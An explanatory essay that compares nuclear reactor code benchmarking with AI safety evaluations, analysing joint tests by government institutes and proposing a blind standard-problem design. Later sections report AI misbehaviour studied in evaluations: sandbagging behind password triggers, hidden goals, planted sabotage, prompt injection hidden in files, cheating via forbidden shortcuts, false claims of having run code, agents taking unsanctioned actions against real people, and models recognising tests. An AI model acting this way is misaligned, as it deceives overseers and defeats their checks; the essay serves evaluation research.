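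The method provides ranges but no probability distributions, so an analyst who applies Wilks's formula must assume some. This weakness may be minor, because when CEA replaced the bell curves for its LOFT inputs with uniform distributions and cut off the extremes, the upper limit for the first temperature peak rose by only 30 kelvin.

A more serious concern is that few experiments are available. GRS has validated ATHLET against FEBA, PERICLES and the American FLECHT tests. If an analyst then derives the code's error ranges from the same experiments, the ranges may be too narrow, because the developers may already have improved the code's fit to those data.

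The CSNI next produced a guideline, SAPIUM, which NEA lists among its 2020 reports. According to NEA, the guideline's central recommendation is to treat inverse quantification as one overall process. The analyst has to consider whether the experiments are adequate for the intended use and validate the ranges after deriving them. These steps address the main weakness of a fit to one set of tests, which is that it can look good without being relevant to the plant.

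ATRIUM was set up to try out the SAPIUM guideline. Its aims include showing that the guideline is practicable, solving problems that arise and possibly revising it (Ghione, Sargentini and Damblin, 2025). The exercises concern an intermediate-break LOCA and cover the flow through the break, which participants in standard problems had calculated poorly for decades. In the final exercise, participants carried the input uncertainties through a simulation of the whole accident.

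The ATRIUM project began in December 2021 and held its final meeting in November 2025, according to NEA's *ATRIUM Project spotlights best practices in nuclear thermal-hydraulics uncertainty quantification*. The CSNI's list contained no ATRIUM report by early 2026, so it has not yet been shown whether the guideline brings different teams' ranges closer together. Even if the ranges agree, they also have to cover measurements that the teams did not use.

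### What a regulator can accept

Under American rules, a plant owner can show that the emergency cooling system is adequate by using either a code with prescribed conservative models or a best-estimate code with an assessment of the uncertainties. With a best-estimate code, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a probability of at least 95% that the plant will stay within the acceptance limits. The limit for cladding temperature is 1,477 kelvin, or about 1,200 °C.

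The IAEA's guidance also describes a mixed approach, in which analysts combine a best-estimate code with conservative initial and boundary conditions. This can make a code usable even if its uncertainty is hard to quantify. It does not avoid the user effect, because analysts still have to choose a nodalisation and code options.

Standard problems show which processes the code has reproduced, where it has failed and how large its errors were. They also help regulators and their technical advisers build their own expertise. GRS, IRSN and the Korean safety institute KINS all made their own calculations in BEMUSE. In Brazil, Pisa's method served as a check on the vendor's method for the Angra-2 plant.

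A good result in a standard problem is not enough to license a code. The applicant has to justify the list of uncertainties and the use of a particular code version and plant model for a particular accident. A standard problem usually covers one accident in one small facility, and the participants may have used a different code version or nodalisation. It also has no pass mark that a regulator could adopt. The applicant has to show that the code is adequate for any new use, however well the code did elsewhere.

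In the Zion results, no participant's upper limit exceeded the regulatory limit of 1,477 kelvin, although their upper limits differed by more than 200 kelvin. Two participants had margins of less than 30 kelvin. One was the Russian designer Gidropress, whose upper limit was 1,450 kelvin after 93 runs and 1,416 kelvin after 999. The extra runs more than doubled its margin without any change to the plant or the code.

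Plant owners also use these methods to support increases in reactor power, which can reduce the margin. As the margin shrinks, the decision depends more on how wide the analyst made the band.

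## How far AI safety evaluators agree when they test the same model

In an AI safety evaluation, the evaluator gives a model a set of tasks and scores its outputs to estimate whether it has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, or a tendency to misbehave, such as helping with fraud. The evaluator runs the tasks through an evaluation harness, which consists of the software, prompts, tools and scoring rules the evaluator has chosen. Two teams with different harnesses can get different scores for the same model, much as analysts using the same reactor code get different temperatures.

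Suppose one team tests a model three times and finds that it solves 70%, 71% and 69% of the tasks, while another team gets 80%, 81% and 79%. Each team's result is repeatable, but the teams disagree by 10 points. If the model can solve 90% of such tasks, neither result is accurate. A team can check repeatability by running its own test again. Another team has to run the test independently to check agreement, and someone has to know the right answer from another source to check accuracy.

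### The government institutes and their three rounds

The best evidence on agreement comes from a network of government institutes that test models jointly. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The document describes new guidance from the network but no fourth round of joint tests.

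| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia; UK for hacking | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two in each strand, anonymous |
| Languages | English, and 14 languages in one test | Ten; English, Japanese and Korean for hacking | Nine in the fraud and leakage strand |
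| Tasks | Arithmetic, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests; hacking | Fraud and leaks of private data; hacking |
| Held constant | Model and public test questions | Harness and settings | Baseline settings |
| What differed | Prompts, output limits, software | Language and human graders | Language and graders; for hacking, one setting at a time |

### Three teams and one arithmetic test

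Only the first round directly compared the teams' numerical results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the model solved 96.4% of the problems in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's output and to the limit on output length. A model that is reasoning correctly scores zero on a problem if the software cuts it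 off before it gives its answer. The correction raised Singapore's score to 96.2% and removed more than 60% of the errors first counted against the model there.

The American and British teams gave margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points. These match the standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, the size of GSM8K's test set:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) ≈ 0.005

This formula accounts only for chance variation in which questions are in the test. It would have given Singapore's first score a margin of about 0.8 points, but that score was more than six points too low. Like the uncertainty bands in reactor analysis, the margin leaves out faults in the tool itself.

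The corrected scores are within 1.6 points of each other, but the teams reached this agreement after seeing one another's results. A standard problem would class the first scores as blind and the corrected ones as open. The correction was legitimate because the teams had found a specific technical cause, but they looked for that cause because the scores differed. If Singapore's harness had contained two faults that cancelled out, the teams would have had no reason to look for them.

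The second test, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about short texts, some of which have no answer in the text. Here the teams deliberately wrote different prompts:

| Team | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines precision P (the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the reference answer) and recall R (the share of the reference answer that the model's answer contains):

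F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "Erlangen" and the model answers "city of Erlangen", P is 1/3, R is 1, and the score is 0.5. Some of the American team's advantage could therefore come from instructions that made the answers shorter, rather than from a better understanding of the text. The data don't show whether this happened, because the American team changed the reasoning and the instructions at the same time.

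The 9.4-point gap reflects how much effort each team put into drawing out the model's ability, which evaluators call elicitation. A regulator who wants to know the most a model can do should prefer the American approach, while a company that expects its customers to write simple prompts may learn more from the British one. A SQuAD2.0 score is of little use to either if the report doesn't describe the elicitation behind it.

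The American institute alone ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages, so it provides no comparison between teams.

### One team runs the test and many grade it

For the second round, the institutes fixed most of these choices in advance. In the main strand, led by Singapore and Japan, members translated prompts from English into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). Singapore ran the prompts through two models with its own software, Moonshot. A third model graded the responses, and then native speakers at the institutes graded them too.

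Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 points of the English results.

This design is good for comparing languages, but it provides little evidence of how far evaluators agree, because almost all the responses came from one team's harness. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenya graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

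Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. In Japan's tests, 63.7% of jailbreaking attempts in Japanese succeeded against one model, so it resisted about 36%. In the shared results, at least one model handled about 50% acceptably. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Japan's seems to come from an automated grader and the shared one comes from people.

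In the second strand, the UK tested Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, including a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts. It fixed the number of attempts at ten and the length of each at 100 messages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing on prompts and software at the start saved time that the teams might otherwise have spent reconciling their results. However, only one team ran these tests, so there were no separate results to reconcile.

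### Changing one setting at a time

The third round tested agents, which are models that can use software tools as well as write text. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of private data, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the agent was directly told to commit fraud, and in others a file it had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Human graders passed 33% to 57% of one model's runs, depending on the language, and 14% to 35% of the other's.

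Many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is about 4 points, and each combination of model and language was run only once. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

The hacking strand is more useful for measuring the effect of evaluators' choices. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models, E and F, on 40 professional-level tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. In each task the agent must find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The baseline was ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each institute then varied different settings and kept the rest fixed, except that the prompt comparisons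 all used a temperature of 1.0.

| Choice | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two alternative prompts | Model E, Intercode | Success fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8% |
| The same two prompts | Model F, Intercode | Success fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E, Intercode | Average score fell by about 39% |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Model E, Cybench | Almost no extra successes |
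| Ten attempts instead of five | Both models | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| One programming tool removed | Both models | Slightly lower success, with far more tokens used |

Seah and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the runs together. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Changes to prompts and tools had no significant effect, and temperature mattered only for Model E. This is limited evidence of stability, because a drop of about five points can matter when a decision depends on a threshold, and the exercise covered only two alternative prompts, both of which added reasoning instructions to a prompt that already worked. The American team's tuning in the first round was more thorough, and the gap there was larger.

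Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. If one token is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and twice as likely at 2. At high temperatures, Model E tried many more different actions but solved fewer tasks. Model F was less sensitive to temperature, apparently because its other settings limited it to the 64 most likely tokens, whereas Model E had no such limit. Reporting the temperature without these other settings therefore leaves out part of the explanation.

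The report's closing summary reverses this finding, calling Model F the sensitive one. The summary is almost certainly wrong, because the detailed analyses agree with each other. In the fraud and leakage strand, South Korea found no significant effect when it varied another model's temperature between 0 and 1, which suggests that the effect may not carry over between models.

Removing a tool had little effect on success because the agents found workarounds. Python was still installed on the machine, so an agent without the Python tool could start it from the command line. On Intercode, Model F used 120 times as many tokens this way as it had with the tool. The test therefore measured the effect of making a tool harder to reach, not of making it unavailable.

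Doubling the token budget barely helped Model E on Cybench, even though it ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures, because the agent often repeated the same failed plan. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might make good use of the extra tokens. The limit for later models therefore shouldn't be based on their finding that success levelled off before 1 million tokens.

The way evaluators count repeated attempts can matter more than how many they make. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time, its average score on that task is 20%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

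1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so for 39. The average success rate across attempts is a fair estimate of the agent's reliability, but the chance of at least one success is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

### When the graders disagree

Software can check the answers to arithmetic problems and hacking tasks, but deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgement. Evaluators increasingly leave that decision to another model because human reviewers are slow and expensive.

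Japan's results from the second round show what this can do to a score. People and the grading model both assessed 400 responses from each tested model:

| | Unacceptable according to people | Unacceptable according to the grading model |
|---|---|---|
| First tested model | 81 | 41 |
| Second tested model | 30 | 11 |

The grading model never rejected a response that the people had accepted. For the first tested model, it disagreed with the people about acceptability in only 10% of cases, but in all of them it accepted a response that the people had rejected, so it found only half as many failures as they did. If the disagreements had been split equally between the two directions, the totals would have matched and the overall score would have been unaffected. Evaluators should therefore report the direction of disagreements as well as the rate.

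The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The grading model often treated the warning as evidence that the response was safe.

People and grading models disagreed more when grading agents. In the third round, one grading model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Both were generally more lenient than people, but stricter than people in Mandarin. If only automated grades were used, differences in a model's measured safety between Mandarin and other languages would partly reflect how strict the graders were in each language.

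Human graders are an imperfect reference too. In the second round, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when shown the same response again. French and English graders reached different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection. The Cantonese reviewers, who worked in Canada, noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright infringement because the poem's copyright had expired there. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, so differences between graders could account for up to a fifth.

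Japan's graders could also see the automated verdict and the model's identity while they worked. This may have biased them towards the automated verdict, in which case the true disagreement was larger. For the third round, Singapore moved the automated verdicts to a separate sheet.

Differences can arise even after grading. In the report on the third round, Canada's chapter gives one model's English pass rate as 57.1%, while France's chapter gives it as 60%. The two institutes may have treated responses marked "not applicable" differently. The gap is larger than some of the differences between languages that the chapters discuss.

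### Faults that lower everyone's score

In one Intercode task, the prompt instructed the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This error directly caused four of Model F's or Model E's ten attempts to fail.

In another task, both agents failed all ten times. In the attempt the evaluators examined, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser.

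A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. These figures are rough because one search term, "Timeout", can also appear when the agent's own program is too slow. An agent could still have solved many of the affected tasks another way, so excluding them all would make the models look better than they are. But the faults may well have made a capable model score too low.

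Comparing teams' scores would not reveal a fault in the task they share. If three institutes run a task with the same wrong file name, their scores all fall and still agree. The wrong insulation formula in ISP-28 had the same effect on reactor calculations.

Graders can also agree on a result but misinterpret it. In the fraud and leakage strand, an agent passed if a malicious instruction hidden in a file had no effect. Canada's evaluators found that both agents did better on some of these tasks in Farsi than in English, but suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. Every grader could agree that an agent passed, and the agent could still become dangerous as its Farsi improved. Some agents also remarked that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently outside one.

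### Which kinds of agreement the rounds measured

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability by one team | Margins for chance only | Three runs in English and two in Japanese, "sufficiently consistent" | Ten attempts per hacking task; one run per language for fraud and leaks |
| Agreement between teams | Yes: a gap of 6.5 points on GSM8K, then 1.6 after corrections | Mostly between graders, plus two reruns | Mostly between graders; the main hacking results are by model and setting, not by institute |
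| Accuracy against a known fact | Answer keys for each question | Human judgement as the reference | Flags for hacking tasks; human judgement for the rest |

The last row needs qualifying, because an answer key shows whether the model solved a particular problem, but nobody had an independent measurement of its overall ability to compare with the three GSM8K scores. Hacking tasks have a similar limit. An agent that finds the flag has shown that it can solve the task, unless it already knew the solution. Low scores are much weaker evidence, because an agent that has the ability may still fail if the evaluator chose a poor prompt or a broken environment.

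Participants did not commit to predictions before the results were known under any of the methods described for the three rounds. After the first round, the institutes discussed pre-registration, in which a team records its method before it starts testing. This would prevent a team from choosing the prompt that gives the most convenient score. Unlike a blind standard problem, it would not require the team to predict the result.

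The network has since concentrated on common methods. The guidance it completed in July 2026 covers model settings, scoring criteria, elicitation, logs and debugging, and builds on American guidance. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had released a draft on automated benchmark evaluations for public comment by February. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Common methods should bring the institutes' scores closer together. But if the institutes also use the same harness, its faults will affect all their scores, and a second team with independently written software will be more likely to find them.

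## Designing a standard problem for AI safety evaluations

The institutes' joint tests had neither sealed predictions nor an independent result to check them against. This design adds both by adapting the CSNI's procedure to AI models. Some of its steps have precedents in AI research, but the combination, the time limits and the worked example are inferred from the reactor exercises and are not any institute's plan.

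### The host, the question and the locked answer

The host holds the model, the tasks and the answer, so it should not also compete, although KAERI did so as host of ISP-50. A developer would be a poor host for a test of its own model because the result could affect its sales. A government institute is a better choice, provided someone else can enforce the rules on it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a referee enforce the rules on both the people preparing the models and the people examining them.

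The host also has to be secure. On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine hacking test. According to its *Incident Report*, agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. For hazardous subjects, the host should run the model on isolated machines and have the teams connect to those, instead of sending them the model.

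Next the host chooses one usable question, such as "On what share of these 200 intrusion tasks can the model succeed?" rather than "Is this model dangerous?" OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluations usually test into three types: whether a model can plausibly do something, how well a safeguard resists attack, and how several models compare under equivalent conditions. An exercise that mixes them will be hard to score, because a team that works unusually hard to draw out an ability helps test whether the model has it but makes the comparison with other models unequal. It also helps to start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm, though UK AISI lists the use of such "risk models" among the network's open questions.

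The host then fixes the reference result against which it will judge the answers. It can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing that result, so that it can later prove it changed nothing. The hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone alters even one digit. If the reference result has not been measured yet, the host fixes the measurement procedure instead.

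### The specification and the sealed predictions

Unlike a completed reactor experiment, a hosted AI model may change. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) warns that a provider's routing, compression or unannounced updates can change a model's behaviour while its name stays the same. The best protection is a frozen copy of the model. If the developer refuses to supply one, the host can first measure how much the answers vary when the model has not changed, then send the same set of prompts every day and look for larger differences.

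The specification also fixes the working time, the computing budget and what counts as success. Success needs a careful definition. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of hacking tests used shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions. If one team accepts successes achieved this way and another rejects them, their scores will differ for a reason unrelated to the model. For the routine parts, the host can draw on the network's own guidance, NAAIMES (2026), which covers existing automated evaluations, most of them tests of capability.

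Each team then submits a sealed prediction of the yardstick, with a range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The range matters because a team that reports 40% give or take 2 points is making a much stronger claim than one that reports 40% give or take 20. Statisticians have a simple rule for scoring 90% ranges, in which lower is better:

score = width of the range + 20 × (distance by which the range misses)

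This removes the incentive that weakened some comparisons of reactor uncertainty bands, where a very wide band could hardly fail.

### Four teams and a reference of 45%

Suppose four teams test a model on 200 intrusion tasks, first with their own methods and then with a shared harness. The host has run a much more thorough evaluation, which the teams have not seen, and found that the model can solve 90 of the tasks, or 45%. The numbers are invented.

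| | Own methods | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 22% | 36% |
| Team B | 35% | 39% |
| Team C | 41% | 42% |
| Team D | 58% | 43% |
| Mean | 39% | 40% |
| Standard deviation | 14.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Mean minus reference | −6 points | −5 points |

The shared harness cuts the standard deviation by almost four-fifths, but the mean moves only one point closer to the reference. The error splits exactly into a part that the teams have in common and a part that differs between them:

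average squared error = (mean − reference)² + average squared distance from the mean

The total is 36 + 167.5 = 203.5 when the teams use their own methods and 25 + 7.5 = 32.5 when they use the shared harness. The square roots are 14.3 and 5.7 points, so a regulator who can afford only one team is much better off with the shared harness. But the common error makes up 77% of the total with the harness, compared with 18% without it, and adding more teams with the same harness would not reduce that error. If the law required extra safeguards at 44%, all four teams would have cleared the model, and their agreement would have looked reassuring.

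The ranges add information that the single figures lack. Suppose Team A used its own methods to produce a range of 17% to 27%. Its score is 10 + 20 × 18 = 370, which is worse than the 100 it would have scored for "between 0% and 100%", a range that gives no information. Team B's range of 28% to 42% scores 74. Team D's range of 43% to 73% scores 30, which is better than Team B's score even though Team B's single figure was closer.

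Team D's 58% also needs an explanation, because the team reported 26 more successes than the thorough evaluation found. Either some of its successes broke the rules or the reference was too low. The host has to read the transcripts to find out which, and the shared-harness results alone would have given it no reason to do so. If the host finds that 30 of the successes used forbidden shortcuts, Team D's score falls to 43%. If the successes are genuine, the reference has to go up.

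The same caution applies to graders. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used AI judges to decide whether models overcommitted when a question left out important facts. GPT-5.5 ranked second when the judge came from its own provider and close to last when the judges came from other providers. The AI judges also graded more generously than clinicians did. A host should therefore exclude judges from the same provider as the model being graded and have people check a sample of the grades.

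### Opening the answers

After the comparison, the host releases the yardstick and the transcripts, and the teams look for the causes of their errors. They should change one setting at a time, as JAERI did when it investigated the scatter in ISP-26. Team A might rerun its test with a longer output limit, then with better tools. If the longer limit alone raises its score from 22% to 34%, the original limit accounted for 12 of the team's 23 missing points.

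Results from this phase can't replace the sealed ones. Taylor and colleagues tried several more techniques after their own exercise ended, and they caution that success at that stage is not strong evidence that the examiners could have won under blind conditions.

The final report should print every sealed answer, however inaccurate, next to its open revision. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports describe the claim under test and the evidence that the result is valid. For a standard problem, that evidence should include the uncertainty of the reference result, since a team can't be blamed for missing the reference by 3 points if the reference could be off by 5.

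### Three possible yardsticks

| Yardstick | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A later measurement, such as a trial with human users | Comes from outside the evaluations | Slow, and impossible for some harms |
| A far more thorough reference evaluation | Works for most abilities | May share the teams' blind spots |
| A property planted in the model | The host knows the answer | May not resemble a natural fault |

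The later measurement is the closest equivalent of a reactor experiment. In a trial with human users, the host could give half the volunteers access to the model and the other half ordinary tools, then count how many in each group complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Teams would predict the difference from their own tests. Such a trial is expensive. If 30% of people succeed without the model and 45% with it, the host needs about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, a measured gain of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 10 points.

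OpenAI has done something similar without recruiting volunteers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a predicted rate for each. For GPT-5.4, they froze their predictions before looking at the rates in real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

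Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The largest error was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

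Williams and colleagues needed a measurement to find the cause of these errors, because comparing results between teams could not have revealed it. They repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users, which removed any error due to changes in what people asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main cause was the difference between the simulated tools and the real ones. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

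The study is still weaker than a standard problem because OpenAI made both the predictions and the measurements, using the same graders. If the graders miss a kind of deception, it will be absent from both the predicted and measured rates, and the prediction will look accurate. An outside host should measure the later behaviour with different instruments.

A thorough reference evaluation is more practical for abilities that nobody wants to see used. The host can allow far more attempts, employ better specialists and train the model on the task. But the reference is itself an evaluation, so the exercise resembles a benchmark more than a standard problem, and it is again hard to decide who is closest to reality, the difficulty Karwat described. Since a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, it is safest to treat the reference result as a minimum estimate of what the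 model can do.

Training also raises the question of when the host stops revealing an ability and starts teaching it. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, one correct demonstration restored full performance in every model trained to hide its ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a partial answer. They trained only a small part of each model's parameters on examples of a behaviour, and models that already had the behaviour in hidden form picked it up more readily than those that did not. The difference disappeared when they trained all the parameters. A host could similarly use a control model without the hidden ability to check that its reference evaluation isn't creating the ability it is meant to detect.

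### Planting flaws in steel

The third yardstick has the longest record, because the PISC trials used it on reactor steel. In the first trial, teams ultrasonically inspected thick welded plates with deliberate flaws, and the standard procedures did rather poorly. The second trial, PISC II, was larger, and the organisers cut the test pieces open after the inspections. Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* describes 50 teams from 15 countries inspecting four pieces with 120 defects over two and a half years.

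Special procedures that combined standard and advanced techniques gave the best results. They were nearly perfect at finding defects and judging them correctly, but processing the data took several weeks in most cases. Ordinary procedures improved when inspectors reported echoes down to 20% of a reference level instead of 50%, but this also led to more reports of harmless marks.

Teams were much worse at measuring the defects than at finding them. Errors in size and position varied widely. The most dangerous defect was a smooth, sharp crack at least 25 millimetres high near the inner surface, because inspectors could underestimate its size. On one test piece, the special procedures rejected every unacceptable defect once the organisers added a small allowance of 3 to 6 millimetres to the reported sizes. The ordinary procedures did not reject them all with any allowance, because the teams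 using them had missed some defects entirely.

Crutzen accepts the criticism that planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and also notes that the teams mostly worked in laboratories and that one plate contained many unintended flaws as well as the planted ones. But the organisers compared echoes from the smooth artificial cracks with those from real fatigue cracks, and found the artificial cracks a good basis for testing. The later *Final results NESC III non destructive testing blind round robin trials* judges the performance in the PISC exercises to be poorly matched to the needs of structural analysis, and reports a new blind trial on two welds between different metals.

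### Planting flaws in models

In 2025 Marks and colleagues proposed "auditing games", in which one group gives a model a known problem and another group tries to find it. They gave human research teams a model with a goal it had been trained to keep secret. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore had AI agents attempt the same search many times.

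Other games used several models at once. Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. They prepared three honest models and two that performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) mixed three models trained to sabotage their developer's work with two harmless ones. The largest collection is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalty.

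| Exercise | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal (Anthropic) | One AI agent | Found in 13% of attempts |
| Hidden goal (Anthropic) | Many agents with pooled findings | Found in 42% of attempts |
| Ten planted behaviours (Anthropic) | An AI agent holding many short conversations | 7 found |
| Sandbagging (Taylor and colleagues) | A human team, without training the models | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
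| Sandbagging (Taylor and colleagues) | The same team, with training allowed | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Open sabotage (Treutlein and colleagues) | A person with an automated auditor | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | An AI agent with ordinary chat | Found in 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | The same agent with the best extra tool | Found in 58.0% of attempts |

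These rates are not comparable. The saboteurs made no effort to hide, and the auditor needed less than two hours. In AuditBench, the agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which raises its success rate. Anthropic developed its agents partly on the hidden-goal game that it then used to test them, so the 13% and 42% may be too high, much as a reactor code can seem more accurate than it is on a test that its developers know well.

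The small samples are also a problem. Someone classifying five models by tossing a coin would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first sandbagging result does not show that the team was worse than chance. It does show the value of including honest models as decoys, because without them a team could have got full marks by accusing every model. The team wrongly accused all three honest models, partly because the other side had trained them to have odd habits, such as using double negatives.

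A single detection rate would have hidden the automated auditor's weakness in the sabotage exercise. The auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts and usually flagged the incriminating ones, but its summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues explain that the evidence got lost among many examples of general bad behaviour. The person caught the other two saboteurs by reading the worst-scoring transcripts.

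How the host plants the behaviour can affect the result as much as who searches for it. With the best extra tool, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Extra tools helped the agent much less on models that had learned from example conversations. A host should therefore plant the same behaviour in more than one way.

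The host also has to check that the planted behaviour is present. In the sandbagging exercise, the password had to raise a model's score by at least 10 points on some task. Kane and colleagues used criteria fixed in advance to screen the AuditBench models they used for how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour. They also tried their method on faults that nobody had planted, such as one Qwen model's tendency to claim that it had run code when it had not. The method picked out that tendency but not two control behaviours. Testing a method on unplanted faults is similar to comparing artificial cracks with real ones, and a host should do it before drawing conclusions about ordinary models.

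A planted property is probably the best choice for a first exercise, because it is relatively cheap and the correct answer is not in dispute. But a regulator can't use it to determine how often a released model will cause harm, which has to be measured later.

### Models change faster than the exercise

A CSNI exercise may take two years. The data that Williams and colleagues used came from four releases of a single product line between August 2025 and March 2026. If an AI exercise took two years, nobody would still be using the model it tested by the time the report appeared.

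The exercise can be much shorter because nobody has to build a test facility. In Taylor and colleagues' final game, the examiners had 240 person-hours for both phases, which is a week and a half for four people. A host that prepares its yardstick before inviting anyone could reasonably allow four weeks for the blind phase, two for the comparison, six for the open phase and four for the report.

The exercise also tests the evaluators' methods, which last longer than any one model. But a method that works on today's models may fail on one that is better at hiding things, so each new round should include an old model as well as a current one. If the teams do well on the old model and badly on the new one, the methods are going out of date.

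### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a breaking pipe, a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. This is the most serious difference between a nuclear standard problem and one for AI safety evaluations.

To investigate the problem, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants in simulated AI companies, with opportunities to sabotage safety work (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively.

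The researchers also asked models to distinguish the simulated transcripts from records of real work at the institute. On ordinary coding tasks, the models' accuracy was close to chance, and the best model was right 62% of the time. On the sabotage tests, the models could still identify the simulated transcripts. Realistic tools and users solve only part of the problem, because the task itself can look suspicious. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might be just as suspicious of the same task in real work, and the test would then still be representative.

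A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own results, and compares how often the model voices this suspicion in tests and in real use.

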